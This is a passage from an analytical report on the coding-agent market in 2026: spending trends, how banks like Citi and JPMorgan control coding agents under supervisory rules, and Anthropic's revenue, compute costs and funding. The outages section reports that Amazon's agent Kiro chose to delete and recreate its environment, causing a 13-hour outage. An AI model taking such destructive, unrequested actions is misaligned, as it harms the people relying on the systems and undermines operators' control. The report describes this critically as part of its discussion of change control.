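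Switching vendors doesn't reduce unattended work, and it may not save money. The consultancy that refused to pay Cursor another $1.25 million expects to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing in 2025, so its refusal is a poor guide to its total demand. Moving from Cursor to Claude Code also sends more of the money directly to a frontier developer.

Many other customers paid more. In May The Information reported that firms were struggling to predict their costs after Anthropic began charging by the token, but were paying the higher bills.

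### Spending has slowed, but use has not

OpenAI's sales grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, but growth slowed sharply in the autumn. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's plan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The newspaper's sources blamed the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2, and said customers had not increased their spending.

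This is only indirect evidence about coding agents, because the total includes consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT as well as business use of Codex. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*, notes that consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI expected. OpenAI also bases part of the total on recent usage charges, so a price cut can keep it from rising even while customers use more.

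Ramp's data track the market for agents more closely. Using Ramp's figures, 许 reports in *AI交易裂缝扩大* that spending on tokens barely grew in August and September. Total AI spending rose 1.65% in October, to a new peak. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but they spent less than in the summer despite using more AI. Much of the recent growth came from customer service, whose share of assigned spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

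Spending by the top 1% of spenders has been erratic. It fell 10% in August, according to Gergely, and rose 9% in October, according to Kharazian. In Ramp's data, these firms account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. Most are venture-backed technology, finance or technical services companies, so a shortage of startup funding could reduce spending on agents even if the agents kept improving.

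Spending is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens. In October, spending rose 1.65% while the price per token fell 21%. If the two figures cover roughly the same purchases, businesses used about 29% more tokens than in September (1.0165 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.29). Revenue can therefore level off while use grows rapidly.

A year earlier, falling prices had raised total spending. The consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450% (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). These figures imply that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. In the summer, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, used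 the same reasoning to explain why AI spending kept rising. By October, 许 reports, Slok was warning that much of the demand might exist only when computing power is almost free.

One month of data is too little to show whether the pattern has ended, and customers may need time to find uses for cheaper tokens. But if extra use now only offsets lower prices, spending may level off near the $34.0 billion that Menlo estimated for coding in September. That would weaken the claim that customers will pay for ever more research, but not the claim that agents are doing more work.

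Growth in use also doesn't have to mean growth in unattended use. If agents worked around the clock, Sundays would account for about 14% of a week's tokens. Ramp's own analysis, *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026), found that the Sunday share of business use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The figures are good evidence against software factories that run nonstop, but they can't show whether anyone is watching the agents that run during working hours. For example, nobody has to start Uber's review agent, but it is busiest when the engineers are because it checks every pull request.

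## How banks and other regulated firms use coding agents

Banks have more reasons than most buyers to keep AI agents under tight control. Supervisors inspect their systems, customers can sue over mistakes, and an hour's outage can stop people from paying their rent. Even so, most big banks haven't refused coding agents. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) reports that in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase blocked outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Citi did the same days later, according to a social media post relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Citi bans AI agents from customer accounts, closing a key fintech door* (2026). By then, engineers at both banks were already using agents to write code.

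### Pilots, access and daily use

A bank that "uses" a coding agent may be running a trial with a few teams, giving licences to all its engineers, or relying on the agent every day. Most published figures give the number of people with access.

Citi seems to have gone furthest with an agent designed to work alone. The bank began using Cognition's Devin in July 2025, two months after Claude Code's general release, and Devin had reached roughly 14,000 Citi engineers by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026* (2026). Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors that spending on technology vendors had fallen 30% in a year and that the project was helping the bank keep more work in-house.

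The $1.5 billion saving is a projection by Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, and Citi has not reported it. If it came entirely from a 30% cut in vendor spending, Citi would have to be paying those vendors $5 billion a year. Citi isn't neutral about AI either, since its venture arm invests in AI companies (Crosman, 2026, *Lending, coding, manual work*).

Goldman Sachs began testing Devin in July 2025. Eleven months later, American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper* (2026) still described the bank's autonomous software engineering programme as a pilot. Goldman's engineers also have Claude Code and GitHub's tools, and for some months its traders and bankers had them too. In October 2026 the bank restricted these tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, citing productivity and risk management, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe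 Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026).

JPMorgan's engineers use Claude Code so heavily that the bank has limited what some of them can spend on it. Blake (2026), in *Claude Code Capped at $2,000 Monthly by JPMorgan*, reports that the cap applies to certain engineers, who can ask for more. In June an executive had warned that some were "spending more on tokens than their salary". Blake writes for a small trade site that relays internal messages, so these details are less certain than those in a company statement would be. But the general picture matches JPMorgan's July earnings call, where the bank said it was advising workers to think twice about their AI use (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage*, 2026).

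The cap is a third higher than Uber's June limit for a single tool. Both mainly constrain engineers who run many agents at once.

Other banks have published less. Barclays expects half of its developers to be using Claude Code by the end of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays Accelerates AI Rollout With Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). Deutsche Bank has given coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers, and the Japanese bank MUFG has built its own alternative to Claude Code. BNY has more than 400 AI-enabled solutions on an internal platform called Eliza, but these include many kinds of applications, so the total is weak evidence of how much of BNY's code an agent writes. JPMorgan has about 1,000 AI use cases, of which only 5% have a "significant" impact, according to Ducellier's *5 % seulement des cas d’usage IA ont un impact « significatif »* (2026).

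| Firm | Tool | Latest public state | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | Devin | About 14,000 engineers, October 2026 | Wide access, daily use unknown |
| Deutsche Bank | Coding assistants | Over 15,000 developers, November 2026 | Wide access, daily use unknown |
| Barclays | Claude Code | Half of developers by the end of 2026 | The bank's own forecast |
| JPMorgan Chase | Claude Code | $2,000 monthly cap for some engineers, September 2026 | Heavy use by some engineers |
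| Goldman Sachs | Claude Code and GitHub's tools | Mostly engineers and quantitative specialists, since October 2026 | Access, recently narrowed |
| Goldman Sachs | Autonomous engineering programme | Pilot, June 2026 | Trial |
| MUFG | In-house alternative to Claude Code | Built by November 2026 | Extent of use unknown |

Evidence from outside the largest banks is older or thinner. Cognition describes using Devin to break up a data system of several million lines of code at Nubank, the Brazilian digital bank, with engineers reviewing each change before merging it. This account comes from the company selling Devin, and such repetitive work suits an agent unusually well. The German insurer Allianz announced in January 2026 that it would make Claude Code available to its employees, but the announcement doesn't show whether they use it. Devin's website shows the logo of Elevance Health, a large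 American health insurer, but doesn't give the date or scale of its use. The drug company Sanofi had been paying for Cursor when it complained about the price.

The British government ran a trial of coding assistants from November 2024 to February 2025 with more than 1,000 staff across 50 departments. Participants estimated that they saved 56 minutes a day, and they used only about 15% of the AI's code without editing it. The trial mostly tested code completion and chat, and such estimates can be far from the truth, as METR's first trial showed. The British trial is mainly evidence that a cautious buyer was willing to try these tools early.

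### The rules that apply

In April 2026, American banking supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance that had shaped how banks test their statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates, such as credit scores. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

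The guidance therefore doesn't cover coding agents. It doesn't cover most of the code they write either, because the definition also excludes ordinary rule-based software, such as the code behind a payment screen. But if an agent writes the code for a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance covers that model just as it would if a person had written it. The bank would be expected to check the model's assumptions, usually before first use, and compare its predictions with real outcomes afterwards.

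Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, even where it applies, but they can still act against violations of the law or unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the footnote as leaving generative AI subject to banks' general duties to manage risk, and notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use it. Stanley (2026) takes the same view in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. This reading seems right, because the agencies tell banks in the footnote to decide on appropriate controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

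The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. OCC (2026) refers to AI throughout as "super intelligence", following an executive order, but it covers ordinary systems, including agents. It suggests that controls should be stricter when a failure would have worse consequences, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

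By this reasoning, the risk of a coding agent depends mostly on what it has access to. An agent that can only propose changes resembles the drafting model, while one that can deploy its own code to the live payment system is closer to the agent that initiates transactions, even if both use the same model and prompt.

The framework also distinguishes two kinds of oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and has the authority and practical ability to step in. A bank can choose between them according to the stakes, the volume of work and whether a mistake can be undone. Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework sets no new expectations for banks, but a large bank will probably pay attention to it anyway, since its examiners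 may use it.

State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, have similar material. In September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

European rules are more binding. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025, requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their systems in a controlled way. The technical standards under the Act require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or carry it out. The Act makes no exception for coding agents, though it was not written with them in mind. An agent could not simply approve its own work, and it is unclear whether a second agent would count as independent.

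The Act also requires a firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology providers, and the firm remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it uses them. For services that support critical functions, it needs audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier. American guidance on third parties likewise leaves responsibility with the bank. A bank that buys Devin or Claude Code therefore has to examine the seller as well as the software. This can delay a purchase by months, but it doesn't limit how long the agent may run afterwards.

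Record-keeping rules vary. American brokerage firms, for example, must keep communications about their business for at least three years. An engineer's instructions to a coding agent may fall under this rule depending on what they concern, so the cautious course is to log everything.

### Why code is easier to admit than a loan decision

Banks had controls for untrusted code long before they had agents, because employees make mistakes, some commit fraud, and banks have bought a great deal of software work from contractors whose engineers they never met. Citi is now moving some of that work from vendors to its own engineers and the coding agent Devin. With few changes, banks can check an agent's code using the process they used for contractors' code.

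Unlike a code change, which can be held for review before release, a lending decision affects the customer immediately, because a rejected applicant has lost the loan, at least for the moment. Suppose an agent assesses 10,000 applications a month and an officer spends 15 minutes checking each assessment. The checking takes 2,500 hours a month, the full-time work of about 15 people, and may cancel most of the saving from using the agent. An engineer can review a change to the application form once, in an hour, and the form then serves all 10,000 applicants.

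Mistakes are also easier to recognise in code than in lending decisions. A test can show within minutes whether a form accepts a valid address. A bank may not know for years whether a loan was a good idea, and it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. American law entitles rejected applicants to the specific main reasons for the decision, which a generative model may not be able to report reliably.

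The contrast is weaker when the code itself makes decisions. An agent that edits the rules for rejecting applications can harm thousands of people by changing a single line. The code still goes through tests and review, but a reviewer who checks only that it runs correctly could easily miss that it treats some applicants unfairly.

### One change on its way through a bank

Suppose a bank's app rejects transfers to anyone with an apostrophe in their name, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix it. The change would typically go through the following steps, though details differ between banks.

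The agent starts in a restricted environment. Blake describes JPMorgan's version, Devspace, which runs Claude in containers on Amazon's cloud. In earlier pilots, developers ran Claude from their own desktops, where it had broader access. In Devspace, the agent gets permissions for one task at a time and the system logs what it does. To fix the apostrophe bug, the agent might be able to read the transfer code and invented customer records, but not real accounts or an employee's passwords.

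This step cuts only permissions. Nobody has to approve each command, so the agent can work for an hour while the engineer is in a meeting.

Next, the agent edits the code and runs the automated tests. Suppose its first fix accepts the apostrophe but breaks the check against a list of sanctioned people, which stores O'Brien as OBRIEN. A test fails, and the agent corrects the code and tries again. Security software then scans the change for known weaknesses, such as code that would let an attacker slip a database command into the name field. If the scan fails, the agent revises the code again. Neither the tests nor the scan reduces the agent's autonomy, and good tests probably increase it by doing checks that a supervisor would otherwise have to do.

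The agent first loses autonomy when it submits its pull request. A second engineer, who neither requested nor supervised the fix, reads the change and decides whether to merge it. Deutsche Bank holds developers responsible for the code they commit, so the engineer who instructed the agent can't blame it for errors. For a system as sensitive as payments, a change manager may also have to approve the release date.

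It is easier for a bank to require a named approver for every change than to require the approver to understand the code. At the company with the doubling target, for example, many human reviews were approvals without a comment.

The release system then installs the new version, which the agent normally has no permission to do itself. The bank might first give the new version to 1% of its eight million app users and watch for failed transfers. If something is wrong, the fault reaches 80,000 people instead of eight million, and the bank restores the old version, which can be done automatically.

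Rollback restores the code, but it can't easily retrieve money that the faulty version sent twice. A change to the structure of a database may also be hard to reverse after customers have added new records. A careful bank would want more human approval for such changes than for a new button. The OCC's framework likewise lists reversibility among the factors for classifying risk.

In this example, the agent works alone for an hour, and its change then waits perhaps two days for human approval. The bank lets the agent run unattended but keeps control over its live systems.

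Goldman's restriction fits this account. Traders had been using the tools to monitor clients' trading flows and to produce text and charts (Cornelißen, 2026, *Goldman Sachs*). In July the bank's technology chief, Marco Argenti, had praised the "vibe coding" of non-technical staff, whose solutions then went to the developers. A tool that a trader builds and uses alone may never reach those developers, and would then skip all the later checks. Goldman gave only brief reasons, so this explanation is likely but not confirmed. BNY instead lets staff across the bank build tools, but on a platform it governs. Harrison (2026), in *Goldman's shift on AI highlights the gap between prototype and production*, expects more institutions to follow Goldman.

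### Outages, refusals and retained data

The best-known outage linked to a coding agent happened at Amazon, which sells cloud computing to many banks. The *Financial Times* reported that one of Amazon's cloud services was down for 13 hours in part of China in December 2025, after engineers let its agent Kiro make changes. Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, because the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and added a requirement for peer review. The agent's bad decision and the user error could both have contributed. A bank with working change control would not have given the agent the access to carry out that decision.

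Comparable evidence from banks is hard to find, partly because they seldom publish the cause of an outage in detail. Even a rise in outages would not prove that agents were responsible. Nine large British banks and building societies told a parliamentary committee that they had 158 IT failures between January 2023 and February 2025, before agents wrote much code. To attribute failures to agents, a supervisor would need to know which changes agents wrote and how often similar changes written by people fail.

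Some banks have restricted AI models because of cost or licensing terms rather than caution about autonomy. On 24 June 2026, Citi turned off Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for its employees because they used too many credits, according to a 404 Media report relayed by Nolan (2026) in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*. The bank recommended cheaper models for code generation. That month, JPMorgan removed Claude from its approved tools in Hong Kong over licensing terms, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*. Goldman had made a similar move in April, according to Crosman (2026) in *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*. Neither JPMorgan nor Goldman withdrew Claude Code from its engineers outside Hong Kong.

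Data retention is a more serious obstacle. A coding agent sends source code and error messages to the servers that run the model, and an error message can contain a password or a customer's account number. AI vendors have commonly kept business customers' prompts for several weeks to investigate misuse, although large customers can often negotiate for the vendor to keep nothing. A bank that accepts the standard terms leaves a copy of sensitive material with another company, where a hacker could steal it or a court could order its disclosure.

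Blake reports that before coding agents existed, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo limited employees' use of tools such as ChatGPT, citing compliance and data security. Citi later gave Devin to 14,000 engineers, so it seems that a suitable contract or technical arrangement can overcome these concerns.

The law firm Morrison Foerster says a bank may want to revisit data retention, deletion and cross-border processing when the model or provider changes. If a vendor wanted to keep prompts sent to its most capable model, perhaps to detect hackers, a bank might have to stay on an older model until its lawyers agreed to the terms.

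The bank may want to keep far more data than it lets the vendor keep. An examiner who asks why a payment system changed will expect a record of the agent's instructions and actions. JPMorgan's Devspace keeps such logs, and Allianz's agreement with Anthropic included a system for recording what the AI does. A bank can reduce the number of companies with a copy of its data by running the model through a cloud provider that already holds it. MUFG's in-house tool may serve the same purpose, although the bank could also have built it to save money. All these arrangements restrict where data goes, but they don't limit how long an agent can run.

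### Whether regulated buyers slow the market

Even a very large bank is a small part of the market for coding agents. Wu also claims that Devin returns about 12 times what customers spend on it, or between six and 15 times in most cases. If Citi's projected $1.5 billion saving were a 12-fold return, Citi would be spending about $125 million a year on Devin, or roughly $9,000 per engineer. Both inputs are the seller's unaudited figures, so this is only a rough estimate. Spending of $125 million would be about 0.4% of the $34.0 billion that Menlo Ventures estimates for the whole market. If twenty banks spending that much all cancelled their contracts, the market would shrink by about 7%.

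Some of the money spent on Devin wouldn't reach frontier developers. Its website says that Devin "mixes and matches models" and advertises savings of up to 60% compared with frontier prices.

Banks don't seem to be particularly late buyers. Citi and Goldman both started with Devin in the summer of 2025, when agents were new to most companies. But banks are slower to go from having access to agents to letting them run unattended for long periods. Goldman's autonomous programme was still a pilot after almost a year, and Barclays was aiming to reach half of its developers when engineers at some technology companies already used agents every day. These cases are consistent with a delay of about a year in the most autonomous uses, though there are too few of them for a real estimate.

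AI suppliers are pushing banks and other regulated firms to go faster. *Stop prompting, start delegating* (Ni, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic's head of banking told an industry conference that the future was agents working autonomously alongside employees. In November Cognition launched Devin Bots, which can oversee software projects for days or weeks, according to *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026).

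Regulated firms probably influence the design of agents more than the pace of sales. They need permissions for each task, complete logs, and a reliable way to stop an agent. Some build these controls themselves. Citi obtained 33 US patents in 2026 on ways to test, route, monitor and shut down AI agents, and paid to speed up six of them (Raman Jones, 2026, *Citi wins string of patents to police AI agents*). This investment suggests that Citi intends to use agents. According to Blake, JPMorgan is planning for agents that run for hours at first, then for days, and eventually for weeks.

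## Customer revenue and investor capital as sources of research money

Sales of a coding agent increase AI research only if the developer has money left after running the agent and investors would not have supplied the same money anyway. Anthropic is the best company for checking both conditions because it sells one of the two leading coding agents and has had to publish its accounts. Investors covered most of its costs in early 2025. A year later customers covered nearly all of them, but by then Anthropic had also committed to buy far more computing power than its current sales could pay for.

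### Who paid for Anthropic's research

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Michael Parekh, 2026). The company took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNBC, as quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
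|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | About $2.3 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | −$0.69 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.57 billion |

These numbers are consistent, even though different reporters took them from different versions of the filing. For example, the two 2026 periods add up to CNBC's total. The compute figure for early 2025 is calculated from Parekh's ratios. He found that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and that its compute costs quadrupled between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

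The most widely quoted number from the filing, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, is of little use for working out who paid for research. About $72.4 billion of the loss came from notes that investors could convert into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company. The operating loss excludes such changes.

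Anthropic's operating costs, calculated as revenue plus operating loss, were about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2025. Customers covered 36% of that and investors covered the rest. The company's entire revenue would have paid for only half of its compute bill.

The first half of 2026 was very different. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill went to research and development, and that Anthropic estimated the cost of serving customers at less than a third. If serving took exactly a third, or $3.0 billion, and research took the other $6.0 billion, revenue less serving compute was $13.3 billion, more than twice the cost of research compute. Whatever the split, revenue covered both, because it exceeded the entire compute bill by $7.3 billion.

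Anthropic also had about $8.0 billion of other operating costs, such as salaries, so it still made a small operating loss. Some of those costs, including shares given to employees, used no cash. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash and that the company spent only $482 million of it on equipment and other capital goods. By early 2026, therefore, customer revenue covered the research and nearly all of the company's other spending.

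Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and to $5.0 billion of compute rented on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The expensive compute is more important than the charge. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter and the compute bill rose by $4.3 billion, so compute absorbed about 80 cents of each additional dollar. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that was for research.

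### How reliable the split is

If serving customers cost at most $3.0 billion in the first half of 2026, it took no more than 18% of revenue. For 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated a far higher share of 60%, based on $2.7 billion of serving compute and $4.5 billion of revenue. Epoch derived its figure from press reports of Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, and called its estimates for the company somewhat speculative. Serving costs probably fell relative to revenue, but a drop from 60% to 18% in about a year is so large that the two figures probably measure different things.

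An estimate by the investment data firm PitchBook (2026) supports the same conclusion. Before the filing became public, PitchBook put Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. That margin implies direct costs of about $6.5 billion, which is more than the $5.6 billion the company spent on all compute that quarter, including research. Either PitchBook was wrong or direct costs include large payments for things other than compute, such as the share of sales that Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep when customers buy Claude through them. A dollar of those payments reduces what a sale contributes to research as much as a dollar spent on compute to serve customers.

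Menlo claims that each dollar spent on developing models brings in $1.70 of revenue, but that revenue must first cover the cost of serving customers. At this ratio, revenue covers model development only if serving takes less than 41% of it. In Epoch's figures for 2025, Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and spent $4.1 billion on research compute, which is $1.10 of revenue for each dollar of research compute. After serving costs, $1.8 billion remained, or 44 cents for each dollar of research compute.

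By the same method, Anthropic took in about $2.70 for each dollar it spent on research compute in the first half of 2026, and had about $2.20 left after paying for serving compute. That is well above Menlo's figure, which presumably includes developers that earn less from their models. Anthropic's figure counts only compute costs, and including researchers' salaries would lower it.

### Most of the investors' money is unspent

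As Mowshowitz reported, Anthropic still has most of the money it raised. By Parekh's more exact figures, it had used up only about $9.4 billion of its $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. (Tully gives a lower cash balance, $122 billion, which would make it $19 billion.)

Anthropic received $110.8 billion from financing in the first half of 2026, when its operations were already producing cash. Working backwards, it must have begun the year with roughly $17 billion, after spending about $13 billion of investors' money. Customers had paid it about $5 billion in total by then. Investors therefore paid for most of the research behind the models that sold well in 2026, and customers have paid for most of the research since.

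The earlier investment was smaller but may have mattered more, because a company with $386 million of annual revenue could not have paid to train a frontier model from its own sales. Without such a model, it would have had no coding agent to sell.

### Commitments of $900 billion

The unspent cash is for future bills. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November listed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A week later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Other articles give lower totals, seemingly because they count fewer of the contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion, and Tully gives $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel.

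Comparing $900 billion with one year's revenue exaggerates the problem, because the payments run until 2045. About $70.7 billion falls in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. Suppose sales stay at that rate until the end of 2030, and that costs other than compute stay at their third-quarter level, leaving out the donation charge:

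| October 2026 to December 2030 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue at $81 billion a year | $344.3 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure commitments | −$451.6 billion |
| Other operating costs | −$95.6 billion |
| Shortfall | −$202.9 billion |

Anthropic could only just pay this, since the cash it held in June and the proceeds of its November share sale come to at most $225 billion. If sales stayed flat, investors would be paying for more than a third of everything the company bought, and it would reach 2031 with little cash and around $450 billion of commitments still to pay. The total also excludes other compute payments mentioned in the filing, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts at $150 billion to $175 billion.

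To meet the commitments from sales alone, Anthropic would need to average about $129 billion of revenue a year, 59% more than the October rate. That doesn't seem out of reach, since its revenue grew 47% in a single quarter. But the contracts set only a minimum, and spending beyond it would be harder to cover. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Another year at that pace would take the rate to about $160 billion, twice the company's current annual revenue. Customer revenue could sustain research at its present scale, but continuing its recent growth would require much higher sales or much more capital.

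Anthropic's customers have made no commitments comparable to its compute contracts. They "can walk at any time", according to the headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Some of the compute contracts are take-or-pay, which means Anthropic pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

This could make research less sensitive to a drop in demand, at least for a while. If many firms stopped using Claude Code tomorrow, Anthropic would still have the chips and could give some of them to its researchers. On the first-half figures, freeing half of the serving compute would add about 25% to research compute. Researchers could probably use it quickly, since Epoch AI found that final training runs take only a small part of research compute at the three companies it examined. Much of the rest goes to experiments. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users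 Documentation* notes that developers may be unable to move to research any capacity that cloud companies use to serve their models. Anthropic would also still owe rent on the chips, so the extra research could last only as long as it had cash or lenders were willing to fund it.

In the funding version of premise 3, the effect is therefore slow. Lower spending on coding agents this year would mainly reduce the computing power that developers can order for later years.

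### How sales help to raise capital

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI leads to more revenue, more revenue to more compute, and more compute to better AI. The loop includes the investment that revenue attracts, which can be much larger than the revenue itself.

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the market valued the company at about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). At that multiple, an extra $1 billion of annual sales would add $40 billion to the company's valuation. The company could raise $2 billion at once by selling new shares worth a twentieth of that increase. The extra sales themselves would provide at most about $1 billion a year for research.

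Investors pay 40 times sales because they expect much higher sales later, so the multiple can change if their expectations do. PitchBook calculated that even the company's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, four to six times the October run-rate. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If it keeps slowing, the multiple could shrink even as sales rise, and the company would then be able to raise less from investors for each dollar of revenue.

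Borrowing works in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that finances data centres and chips for Anthropic. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips. A company created for this one deal borrows the money from investment funds and banks, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and the chip company Broadcom covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

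Broadcom has good reason to make this promise, because it profits when customers install more of these chips. The promise also makes the debt cheaper. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest protected portion, which is $24 billion, and 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion. At the higher rate, interest on the $24 billion would be $660 million more a year. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, because the protected lenders also get repaid first.

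Anthropic announced this programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, and arranged much of the financing before its sales rose sharply. Lenders were willing to fund a huge expansion of compute on fairly little revenue, which is a serious objection to the idea that customer revenue had to come first. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute.

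But the lenders expect Anthropic to repay them, which it can do only from sales or new capital. They were counting on future customers, and probably expected much of the revenue to come from coding, since Claude Code was already bringing in $1 billion a year by November 2025. If businesses had shown no interest in coding agents, the lenders would have wanted another convincing source of revenue or a bigger promise from Broadcom.

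Google, Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, but they also rent computing power to it, buy its models and compete with it, as Forlini describes. When one of them invests a billion dollars, Anthropic may pay much of it back in rent for computing power. Their investments depend less on sales of coding agents than a pension fund's would, because they gain a customer for their data centres as well as a stake in Anthropic.

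### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

If research depended heavily on investors' enthusiasm, a sharp fall in AI shares should have made money hard to raise. Anthropic held its IPO during such a fall. In late October, Tully gave an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout* reported that by early November large investors were questioning even $1.5 trillion, and that a smaller or later share sale seemed possible. Two days before trading began, Condon (2026) reported in *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* that financing costs were also rising.

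The sale went ahead anyway and was the largest in history, raising $93.5 billion at $83 a share. On the second day of trading, the price fell about 10% to $87.28, still above the sale price.

If Anthropic's valuation falls after it sells shares, the company keeps the money it raised but has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount again. To raise $50 billion at a valuation of $1.6 trillion, roughly the figure Reuters gives if every promised share is counted, it would have to sell about 3% of itself. At half that valuation, it would have to sell about 6%. Existing shareholders would dislike that, but it would hardly stop research.

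So far, the fall suggests that a frontier developer with fast-growing sales can still find capital when investors are nervous. This is a mild test because Anthropic had more than $130 billion in June and could have waited. The share price may also be a poor measure of confidence for now. Reuters cites an estimate that funds that copy a stock index could buy up to 30% of the shares by the end of the year, and those funds buy regardless of what their managers think of AI. A company losing money quickly and needing new capital within months would be a much better test.

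### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so customers covered about 48% of its adjusted costs. In 2025 they covered 38% of its costs, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, takes the 2025 figures from an audited statement that reached the press.

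The corresponding figure for Anthropic was 97% in the third quarter, but the two percentages aren't fully comparable. If a firm buys $100 of Claude through Amazon, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and Amazon's share as a cost. On similar sales, OpenAI counts only the part it receives. Anthropic's method adds the same amount to revenue and costs, which pushes its percentage closer to 100 without changing its profit or loss. The losses are a safer comparison, and OpenAI's was many times larger.

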